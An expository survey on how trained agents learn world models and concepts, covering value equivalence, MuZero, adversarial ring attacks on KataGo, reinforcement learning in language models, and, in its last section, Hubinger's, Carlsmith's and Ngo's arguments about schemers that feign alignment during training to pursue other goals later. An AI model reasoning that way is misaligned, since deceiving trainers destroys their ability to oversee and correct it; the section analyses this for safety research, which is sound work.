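### Models that are right for one goal

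An agent with limited capacity should not try to model everything, according to Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like value iteration, many planning methods repeatedly update an estimate v of each state's value. For a given policy π, the update is called the Bellman operator:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here E averages over the actions a that π may choose and the states s′ that may follow. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions will behave the same with either model.

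Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it puts away, whether in the cold room or the dry room. The left chute sends a parcel to the cold room nine times in ten and to the dry room otherwise, and the right chute does the reverse. Without discounting, each chute is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. A model that merges the two rooms into one state, "put away", gives the same values, and so does a model that swaps the two chutes. Both are value equivalent to the accurate model for this reward, and the robot does its job perfectly with any of the three.

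Then someone asks the robot to put a parcel of medicine in the cold room. The cold room is now worth 1 and the dry room 0, so the left chute is worth 0.9 and the right chute 0.1. The merged model can't express this goal because it treats the two rooms as one. A robot using it can only pick a chute at random and succeeds half the time, which is 0.85 bits worse than a robot with the true model. A robot with the reversed model can express the goal but is wrong about which chute leads to the cold room. It confidently picks the wrong one and succeeds only one time in ten, which is worse than choosing at random.

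Training on both goals would rule out both faulty models. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. With enough policies and functions, only the true model remains, provided the agent can represent it. Grimm and colleagues also bounded how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. If the model must be right about 50 independent functions under all four actions, up to 20,000 of those numbers remain undetermined. With 100 independent functions, the whole table is determined. A model that is right about some functions is also right about their weighted sums, so it handles a new goal equally well if every value function that comes up in planning is such a sum.

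An agent's concepts also limit what it needs from a model. Grimm and colleagues point out that if an agent groups states together to estimate their value, it cannot distinguish two models that have the same transition probabilities between groups. A system with coarse concepts therefore gains nothing from a finer model, and while it uses a coarse model it has no reason to refine its concepts.

Modeling only what matters for the task has benefits. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state, using data from random actions in simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, whereas classical methods may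 waste effort on them. But an unrelated aspect can become relevant later, as the temperature of the two rooms did for the robot when the medicine arrived.

### Testing MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game, but MuZero has to learn a model. Its network turns the current state into a list of numbers and predicts how each action will change the list. Training compares the network's predicted rewards, values and action probabilities with targets from real play and search. It does not require the network to reconstruct the board or screen, so the list need not describe either. Grimm and colleagues treat MuZero as an application of value equivalence and suggest that it performs well because its training covers many policies and functions, perhaps enough for planning in complex environments.

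To test how far this coverage extends, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. They measured the model's value prediction error for a sequence of actions, which is the difference between the total discounted reward the actions produced and the total the model predicted.

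The predictions were very accurate for the agents' own behaviour over a few steps, but the errors grew for predictions further ahead, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the result. Longer training seemed to make this pattern clearer, possibly because the agents settled into fixed habits and tried fewer alternatives.

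He and colleagues also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A model cannot help a search find a good policy if it does not rate that policy highly. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

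When MuZero plans, its search normally favours actions that its policy network already rates highly. In the last test, He and colleagues removed this guidance so that the search treated all actions equally, and estimated the value of distant states by simulating random play. With the true model, this search worked well in Cart Pole. With MuZero's model, it worked only partly in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the guidance helped, partly because it kept the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicted well.

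All these tests used the reward on which the agents had trained. A new reward would usually require unfamiliar policies, so the same errors would appear. MuZero's model also predicts the old reward and nothing else about the outcome, so someone would have to train a decoder to read the new reward from the list of numbers. Nothing in training specifically encouraged the list to contain that information, and these experiments did not measure how much it contains by accident. They also covered only small, deterministic tasks. He and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to related methods that train the model with additional losses, such as predicting the next observation.

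### Circular groups in Go

The chess and Go programs plan with exact rules toward a goal that never changes, but training can still miss concepts that the goal requires. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) showed that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, badly misjudges whether a group that forms a ring is safe.

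Researchers found a weakness in the Go program KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary started from random weights and trained with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. When KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. When KataGo ran 10 million, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

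The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it must have beaten KataGo by exploiting a specific gap. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often only one move before. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the adversary's games. He then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. People have also beaten several other strong programs this way.

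Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position containing a ring with its activity after they changed one stone to break the ring. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. When KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, the same channels changed in a similar way. The network therefore encodes the two positions differently, unlike the fruit robot, which encodes sweet and sour apples the same way. It seems to lack the concept of a ring that the opponent can capture, which would have to affect its estimate of who is winning.

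KataGo trained on games against itself, and neither side knew how to attack a ring, so the safety of a ring rarely decided a game. The reward favoured understanding ring safety, because a player who understands it wins games that KataGo loses, but the training games gave the network little opportunity to learn it.

### How well later defences worked

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary could beat them again with a slightly different ring.

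Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's usual convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from nearby points, with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can affect any other. The table gives the results of attacks that used rings. The May 2023 result is from Wang and colleagues, and the others are from Tseng and colleagues.

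| Defended program | Search simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's result counts against the hypothesis of KataGo's developer that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the failure instead. A program that only plays against an opponent with its own habits may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side challenges.

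In the nine-round defence, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the last adversary almost every time and still beat the older ones. It then lost to the next adversary, which used a ring of a different size or put different stones inside it. People see little difference between these rings and defend against all of them equally easily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks' representations did not generalise smoothly from one variation to another. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring from its training examples, rather than the general concept that novices learn from a short explanation.

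These defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained adversary won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round program at 512 simulations per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, but they found that discovering the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Training on reward can therefore teach the missing concept, at least piece by piece, but only if something else first supplies games that depend on it.

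### Blocked positions in chess

AlphaZero has similar gaps in chess. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested it on Penrose positions, a set of puzzles that includes blocked positions, in which neither side can make progress. In one example, White has only two legal moves, and both lead to a draw. AlphaZero's network alone predicted a win for White after either move, but adding search corrected the prediction to a draw.

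But such corrections take computation, and a version of AlphaZero trained with a faster configuration did poorly on the Penrose positions and another set of difficult puzzles. When AlphaZero could start training games from the puzzle positions, its network learned to evaluate them better, and it solved more of them. It improved on the same puzzle sets it had trained on, so the result does not show that it learned a general concept of a blocked position. It may have learned something narrower, as KataGo did with rings.

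### Why competence at many goals requires a model

A model trained on one reward can be wrong about a great deal, but Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers never built one explicitly. The closer the agent comes to the best possible chance of success, and the longer its goals, the more precisely the transition probabilities can be worked out from its choices. The theorem assumes that the environment is fully visible, that the agent could get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

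To see how the proof works, suppose the agent's model includes a 0.3 chance that pressing a certain button opens a door. An examiner asks the agent to press the button 50 times and to choose one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If r is 5, a competent agent chooses the second goal, and if r is 25, it chooses the first. As r increases, an optimal agent switches at r = 15, the median number of openings, which gives the examiner an estimate of 15/50, or 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

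This works even if the agent is not good at its goals, as long as it can pursue long ones. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of up to 501 steps reveals the probabilities as precisely as an optimal agent does on goals of up to 51 steps. The proof uses only a small set of simple goals. Richens and colleagues infer that learning a modest range of tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to pursue any goal stated in the same terms.

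Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. To choose the best chute for either room, the warehouse robot only needs to know which chute is likelier to lead there, not whether the chance is 55 or 95 percent.

Training on a single reward can also leave out rare events. With goals of up to 51 steps, even an optimal agent's policy might reveal a one-in-a-thousand probability only to within about six in a thousand, so the agent may ignore the event. This would hardly hurt its overall performance, but someone could then give it a goal that depends on the event, or an opponent could deliberately cause the event, much as the adversary did with rings in Go.

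The theorem is consistent with Grimm and colleagues' result that as functions are added, fewer models work for all of them. It also suggests why MuZero's model was poor. MuZero was trained on one reward, and its designers had no reason to expect competence at others, so the theorem does not imply that its model should be accurate.

### Goals about features that the model omits

The theorem's goals and the model it recovers use the same list of states, but the theorem does not specify what that list should include. Suppose the fruit robot's states record only colour and size. A robot that achieves every goal about colour and size has an accurate model of them, but it may know nothing about sugar. It would have to learn about sugar only if some of its goals mentioned sweetness.

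A feature missing from the list can still matter if it affects the features on it. Suppose sweet fruit turns brown sooner. Two fruits that look identical today can then have different chances of being brown tomorrow, so colour and size alone no longer have fixed transition probabilities, and the theorem's assumptions fail. A robot rewarded for delivering fruit while it is still red would do better if it could estimate a hidden quantity from how quickly each fruit changes. That quantity would largely track sugar, even though sugar is not part of the robot's reward. Richens and colleagues said it was unclear what an agent in such an environment would have to learn about latent variables, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* addresses this case.

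## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new concepts

AlphaZero started from random weights, so any chess concept in the trained network came from training on wins and losses. A language model, however, is pretrained before reinforcement learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, which gives it concepts for most things people write about. If it gets better at mathematics after training on a reward, it may have acquired new concepts, or it may just have become more likely to use the ones it had.

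In the usual method, the model attempts a question several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* explains a weakness of this. In the common version, called GRPO, each attempt i in a group gets a weight, and training strengthens attempts with positive weights and weakens those with negative ones:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

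Here r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a right answer less than 2 percent of the time. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because every game has a winner.

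### Comparing models over many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared language models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

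The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a trained model always solves three problems out of ten and never solves the others, so it scores 30 percent for any k. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each of eight problems and no chance on the other two. It scores 1.6 percent at k = 1 but about 74 percent at k = 128.

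Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several families of models. The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered pass@256. On a hard mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

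A model given many attempts can also guess a correct answer, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely got right. In a set of school mathematics problems, it had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these.

They also tested whether the trained model's answers were ones that the base model might have written. Perplexity measures how surprising a text of T tokens is to a model:

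perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t) )

Perplexity is computed from P(y_t), the probability that the model gave to each token given the tokens before it, and a perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the answers the base model itself tended to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's distribution already contained the trained model's reasoning.

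This test is weaker than the pass@k comparison because it used only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a few decisive ones. A solution can therefore have low perplexity under a model that would almost never produce it. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to all but ten of them and 0.3 to those ten. Its perplexity is 1.12, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. But if the solution fails unless all ten tokens are correct, the base model gets all ten right only about once in 170,000 attempts.

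### Problems that come within reach and problems that drop out

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), Liu's team claimed that longer training lets a model solve some problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model.

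Later measurements make the two positions look less opposed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the gains did not show in the total number of solvable problems. Chance explains some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time.

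*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a model with a trillion parameters was trained with reinforcement learning, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. It attributes the early gains to reasoning patterns that had been dormant since pretraining. This suggests that scale alone does not let reinforcement learning keep widening the range of problems a model can solve, at least with this method. *PRISM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a model with 8 billion parameters steadily improved at programming tasks on which its pass rate had been zero before reinforcement learning.

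Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's score by helping it finish its answers within the limit on how many tokens it may write. A base model may run out of tokens before it answers, so *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. This test is lenient, because a model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all eight 43 percent of the time. Even so, the paper's subtitle sums up the gains as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

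*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. According to the paper, sustained training may still add modest improvements in reasoning if the model has room to improve.

Cai and colleagues expanded the range of problems their models could solve, but with a teacher's help. In each of three rounds, they identified problems just beyond the model's reach, gave it a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every k. Reinforcement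 learning needs some initial successes to reward, and a teacher can supply them, so these gains do not show that reinforcement learning could have found those successes alone.

### New combinations of known skills

Benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model has gained new skills, because nobody knows exactly what it learned in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by inventing 25 operations on strings and giving them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated adjacent letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". They first taught a model with 8 billion parameters to carry out each operation by name. Then they hid the definitions and trained it on nested operations, where one is applied to the output of another. They tested it on nested problems built from operations that had not appeared in this second stage.

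| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reward for pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions also improved the model on deeper nestings it had never practised, and its lead over the starting model grew with more attempts. For five nested functions, for example, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt (pass@1) to about 25 with 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). Yue and colleagues saw the opposite trend on benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues think that benchmarks mix hard problems like these with many that the base model can already solve, so the model has little need to learn a new skill during training.

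The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With three numbers, a model that had learned both nesting and basic Countdown skills reached 35 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for a model that had learned only the basic skills. A model that had learned nesting but no Countdown failed completely, so nesting was of no use without the basic skills.

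An earlier paper, *OMEGA* (2025), found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually could not combine them, and that their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. The models had not trained on problems that needed both skills at once, and Yuan and colleagues' model failed in the same way when they rewarded it only for single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

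Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result. Their model did arithmetic on 11 numbers represented by arbitrary symbols. In some problems it had to find the result of a series of steps, which suits working forwards. In others it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits working backwards. After seeing examples of both methods, the model learned through reward which one to use, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47.0 to 95.7 percent. A model that had seen only the forward method never learned through reward to work backwards, and its accuracy at finding the starting number stayed at about 11 percent. A model taught to work backwards reached 96 percent on the same problems.

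Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reward did not teach their model to chain problems together unless it had already seen short chains, and they note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve pairs of functions given enough attempts, so some of its attempts earned reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained directly on chains of three to five parts, with eight attempts per problem, and a model that had never seen a chain may almost never have solved one. Their model was also much smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters.

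Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. The harder problems need more steps than fit in 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the network solved nothing before reinforcement learning, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, it solved some with 16 attempts per problem.

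The network invented shortcuts. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step, and the network began to write that step directly. The shortcuts overtook the basic steps about 12,500 iterations into training, and the network reused them across problems. A network trained to imitate its own successes also found shortcuts, but far more of them were invalid. This is because GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose an invalid step occurs in 2 of 4 successful attempts and 9 of 12 failures. GRPO gives each success a weight of 1.7 and each failure a weight of −0.6, so the step's total weight is 2 × 1.7 − 9 × 0.6 = −2, and GRPO discourages it. Imitation uses only the successes, so it copies the invalid step.

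The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. It was tested on four levels where step-by-step solutions would exceed the length limit. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems on these levels, with 16 attempts at each problem. Before that training, it rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required it. These problems are hard because of the length limit, so the results don't show that the base model would fail with a higher limit. They do show that reward can build a new procedure from parts the model already had. Those parts had to be well learned beforehand, since networks that had rarely seen several reductions in a row during pretraining never reliably developed the shortcuts.

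### What changes inside the model

Success rates are indirect evidence about concepts, since a model can solve more problems without computing any new distinction. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studied a model whose pass@1 on 120 competition problems had nearly doubled with reinforcement learning, from 10.00 to 19.32 percent. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. In one example, the base model counts two families of solutions without noticing that they overlap, while the trained model checks for the overlap. The base model could evidently continue from such a check, so it seems to have had the concept of an overlap but failed to check for one.

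*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by steering a base model's internal activity. The researchers used a classifier extracted from a trained model to choose when to induce particular reasoning behaviours in the base model, which then recovered much of the trained model's performance.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning creates new features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) scored internal features by their link to reasoning and found 13 whose scores were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper takes this as evidence that training built them from scratch. That is possible, but a feature that is inactive on the test problems might respond to other text. Most features in the stable core were already in the base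 model, and training only amplified them.

The newest models' successes in mathematics are only indirect evidence that reinforcement learning gives models new concepts. When a commercial model solves a problem that its predecessors could not solve, the success could come from pretraining, teacher-written solutions, reinforcement learning or the extensive sampling that is often used. To credit reinforcement learning, someone would have to test the model from before that training on the same problem, with as many attempts and as much room to write. Even a proof of a new theorem need not involve a new concept, because it can be a new arrangement of known lemmas. A proof that introduced a useful new definition would be better evidence, though the definition would itself consist of older concepts.

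### A new word or a definition in the prompt

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to give a language model a concept by adding one new word to its vocabulary, which takes less compute than retraining the whole model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. The method adjusts only the new word's list until the model responds to the word the way a set of examples demonstrates, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

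In one case, the researchers trained a new word to make a model give incorrect answers, starting from the numbers that represent the word "single". When they asked the model questions such as what kinds of response the new word describes, it described incorrect answers, though not every question produced a useful description. New words also worked better than examples in the prompt for getting answers with two or three properties at once, such as being short and containing numbers.

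Since the network's weights don't change, the new word probably works by selecting and combining distinctions that the network can already compute. The word is a pointer in the sense of the pointers problem, and examples determine what it refers to. The word for incorrect answers depends on what the model knows about the correct ones, so the model can't reliably be wrong on purpose when it doesn't know the answer.

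A prompt can give words new relations to each other without any training, though these relations last only as long as the prompt does. In the graph-traversal task of *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), the prompt contains a sequence of words that traces a path through a hidden network, such as a ring. Nothing in the prompt describes the ring, but as the model reads, its internal representations of the words take on a ring-shaped arrangement.

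Yuan and colleagues used both kinds of learning to teach their string functions. They showed the model each function's definition, collected its correct answers, and then trained it on those answers with the definition removed. The model could then apply func_16 from its name alone. Reward could not practically have replaced the definition, because a model that sees only a meaningless name has to guess what the function does. Its guesses are almost all wrong, so nearly every group of attempts has zero weight.

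The same reasoning applies to a goal given to a language model in words. Suppose a hospital asks for "homeworthy" discharge letters, meaning that they list every change of medicine, use no abbreviations and fit on one page. The model already has the concepts in this definition, so it can write some homeworthy letters at once, and a clerk can recognise them. Attempts, corrections or rewards can then make the model reliable, and if the hospital uses the word often, it may be worth training a new word.

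The hospital might instead define a homeworthy letter as one that keeps the patient from being readmitted within a year. The model can represent that definition too, and can use information about readmissions from its training text to write a better letter. But the hospital would have to wait a year for the result, which depends on much besides the letter, so it might reward letters that doctors predict will work. The model would then learn what persuades doctors, much as an agent rewarded by a diamond tester learns to make moissanite.

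If the hospital could recognise homeworthy letters but not define them, labelled examples might still be enough, provided the difference showed in the letters and the model already computed something close to it. If homeworthiness depended on how each patient's family reads, and the records gave no evidence of that, then however large its vocabulary, the model would lack the information it needed, like the fruit robot without a sugar sensor.

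## Arguments that training limits misaligned goals to simple functions of learned features

The hospital stated its goal of homeworthy letters in words, but no one states the goals that a system picks up as a side effect of training. Those goals have to develop from whatever the network computes, and some researchers infer that this limits which misaligned goals an AI could end up with. This inference often conflates two claims, only one of which is substantive.

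The weak claim is that a trained system's goal is some function of its learned features. The fruit robot, for example, may favour red fruit but not sweet fruit as such. This is nearly a truism and rules out little, because a function of features can be as long and irregular as the system has room to store.

The strong claim is that training limits misaligned goals to simple functions of learned features. For example, the goal might be to make a single feature, or a short combination of a few, as strong as possible. This would rule out nearly all the functions that the weak claim allows. Because the strong claim is about what training does, it needs evidence or argument, and most of the arguments come from a debate about whether AIs will learn to deceive their trainers.

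### Why training might prefer short goals

Wentworth gave one version of this argument in a comment on Turner's diamond proposal. Turner had argued that reward would become tied to the concept of diamond because the network already had that concept. Wentworth replied that the network would have "diamond" but not yet "approach a diamond" or "produce diamonds", which also require some concept of the body it controls. In his view, training has to build such goals out of an internal language, as a speaker builds sentences out of words, so rival goals should be compared by the length of their sentences in that language.

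Limiting goals to simple functions of learned features does not favour the goal that the trainers intend. Suppose the people giving rewards regularly mistake cut glass for diamond under bright lamps. The goal "approach diamonds, and cut glass under bright lamps" is slightly longer to state than "approach diamonds", but it earns more reward. Wentworth expected any such regular error to have a fairly short description in terms of the network's learned concepts. Turner was undecided on this, but he thought that an agent with many separate motives would probably have some that suited people.

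"Short" and "simple" need a measure, and Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* distinguishes several. The paper comes from his report on schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. One measure is the length of a computer program that does what the network does. That length depends on the programming language, the same problem Goodman raised with green and grue. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters, or weights, that the network uses for the task, because they are a resource that training actually has to allocate. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple only because it is probable. In a town where half the people are men, "the murderer is a man" needs only one bit of evidence, however complicated men are.

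If simplicity is measured by how few weights an algorithm uses, training plausibly favours simple algorithms because they leave more weights free for other work that earns reward. Carlsmith also mentions evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions before training starts, though he has not looked into it closely.

### What it costs to point at a concept

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) applies this preference to goals. He treats a model as a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal, and adds up their complexity. He also assumes training so varied that only a model that fully understands what its designers want can score perfectly. Every model that scores perfectly then needs much the same world model and procedure, and only the goal can differ.

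Three kinds of model would pass such training. The first has the designers' goal written out inside it. The second has a pointer, an instruction to find out what the designers want and do that. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that has no built-in picture of its mother and follows the first thing it sees. The duckling's rule is short, but it fails if the first thing it sees is a person, and a pointer that never failed would have to be longer. The third has an unrelated goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, and infers that pleasing its trainers now will let it collect coins later. As the designers' wishes get more complicated, the first two goals take longer to describe, but the third does not. Hubinger concludes that training is likely to produce deceptive models.

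The deceptive model also has to know what its trainers want, but Hubinger argues that it can work this out each time it runs, which uses computing time but no extra weights. He concedes that he doesn't know how large the advantage is. If it is 10 bits, designers could probably overcome it, but if it is 10,000, they might have to rebuild their training methods.

Carlsmith thinks a schemer saves very few parameters by having a goal simpler than honesty. Suppose that one percent of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, a millionth of the model. The saving is even smaller than this, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to pretend to be honest. Once a model has a concept, its goal only has to refer to it. Pleasure may be a simpler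 concept than wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and passing beauty, but it is hard to see why a model that understands both would need many more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

References to different concepts could still differ in length. Carlsmith imagines concepts stored in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing the first number in binary takes 4 digits and the second takes 17. He limits such differences by noting that if the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label is enough to tell any one from all the others. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model. He offers this as an aid to intuition and doubts that real networks contain anything like a numbered list.

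If the estimate is roughly right, a preference for simplicity barely favors one of the system's concepts over another as a goal. It much more strongly favors goals the system has a concept for over goals it has to spell out, such as owning grue stones. This is the best reason to expect trained goals to be short when stated in the system's own concepts, but it gives no reason to expect them to be short or sensible in anyone else's.

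A very strong preference for simplicity would also have odd results. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal in a complete model of the world, training that selected only for simplicity should produce hydrogen maximizers, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because he doubts that the path training takes can be ignored. Goals that came up often in training might be simpler to specify, but the designers' intended goal would have the same advantage, since it came up often too.

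Hubinger gives a second account for the case where the result of training depends on the path it takes. Early in training, the model learns rough stand-ins for its task, such as a crude detector for gold coins. If an update then turns a stand-in into a long-term goal, the model immediately has a reason to use everything it knows about what its trainers want, so its score jumps. After that, its score no longer depends on which goal it has, and the stand-in stays as it was. In this account, the final goal is a simple function of *early* features, which the model has since improved on. A goal that started as a crude coin detector may need translating once the model's concept of a coin has improved, and that translation would be ambiguous.

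### Does greater intelligence compress goals?

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a more ambitious argument that simplicity shapes goals more strongly as systems become more capable. He offered it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view and did not fully endorse it. The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is largely compression. Recognizing a cat in an image replaces thousands of pixel values with one pattern, and a physical law replaces a long table of measurements. More intelligent systems should therefore have more compressed representations. A system represents its goals as well as its beliefs, so its goals should be more compressed too.

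Ngo then asks which goals are simplest. One candidate is a goal whose total score is the sum of the scores of many separate parts, because it doesn't depend on how the parts interact. Broad scope also makes a goal simpler. "Fill this room with squiggles" depends on what counts as a room, a human concept with many borderline cases, whereas "fill every place I can ever reach" needs no such boundary. Together, these properties describe an agent that wants to tile the universe with copies of some small pattern that means nothing to people. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a squiggle maximizer.

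Ngo argues that reward may not stop this drift, even though trainers do not reward tiling the universe. He points out that a system that understands its training may behave well for strategic reasons, whatever its goal. Its behaviour then no longer depends on the details of that goal, so reward does not counteract any pressure to simplify it. He compares such a system to extreme hedonic utilitarians, who start from ordinary moral views, simplify them for consistency, and end up wanting to fill space with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

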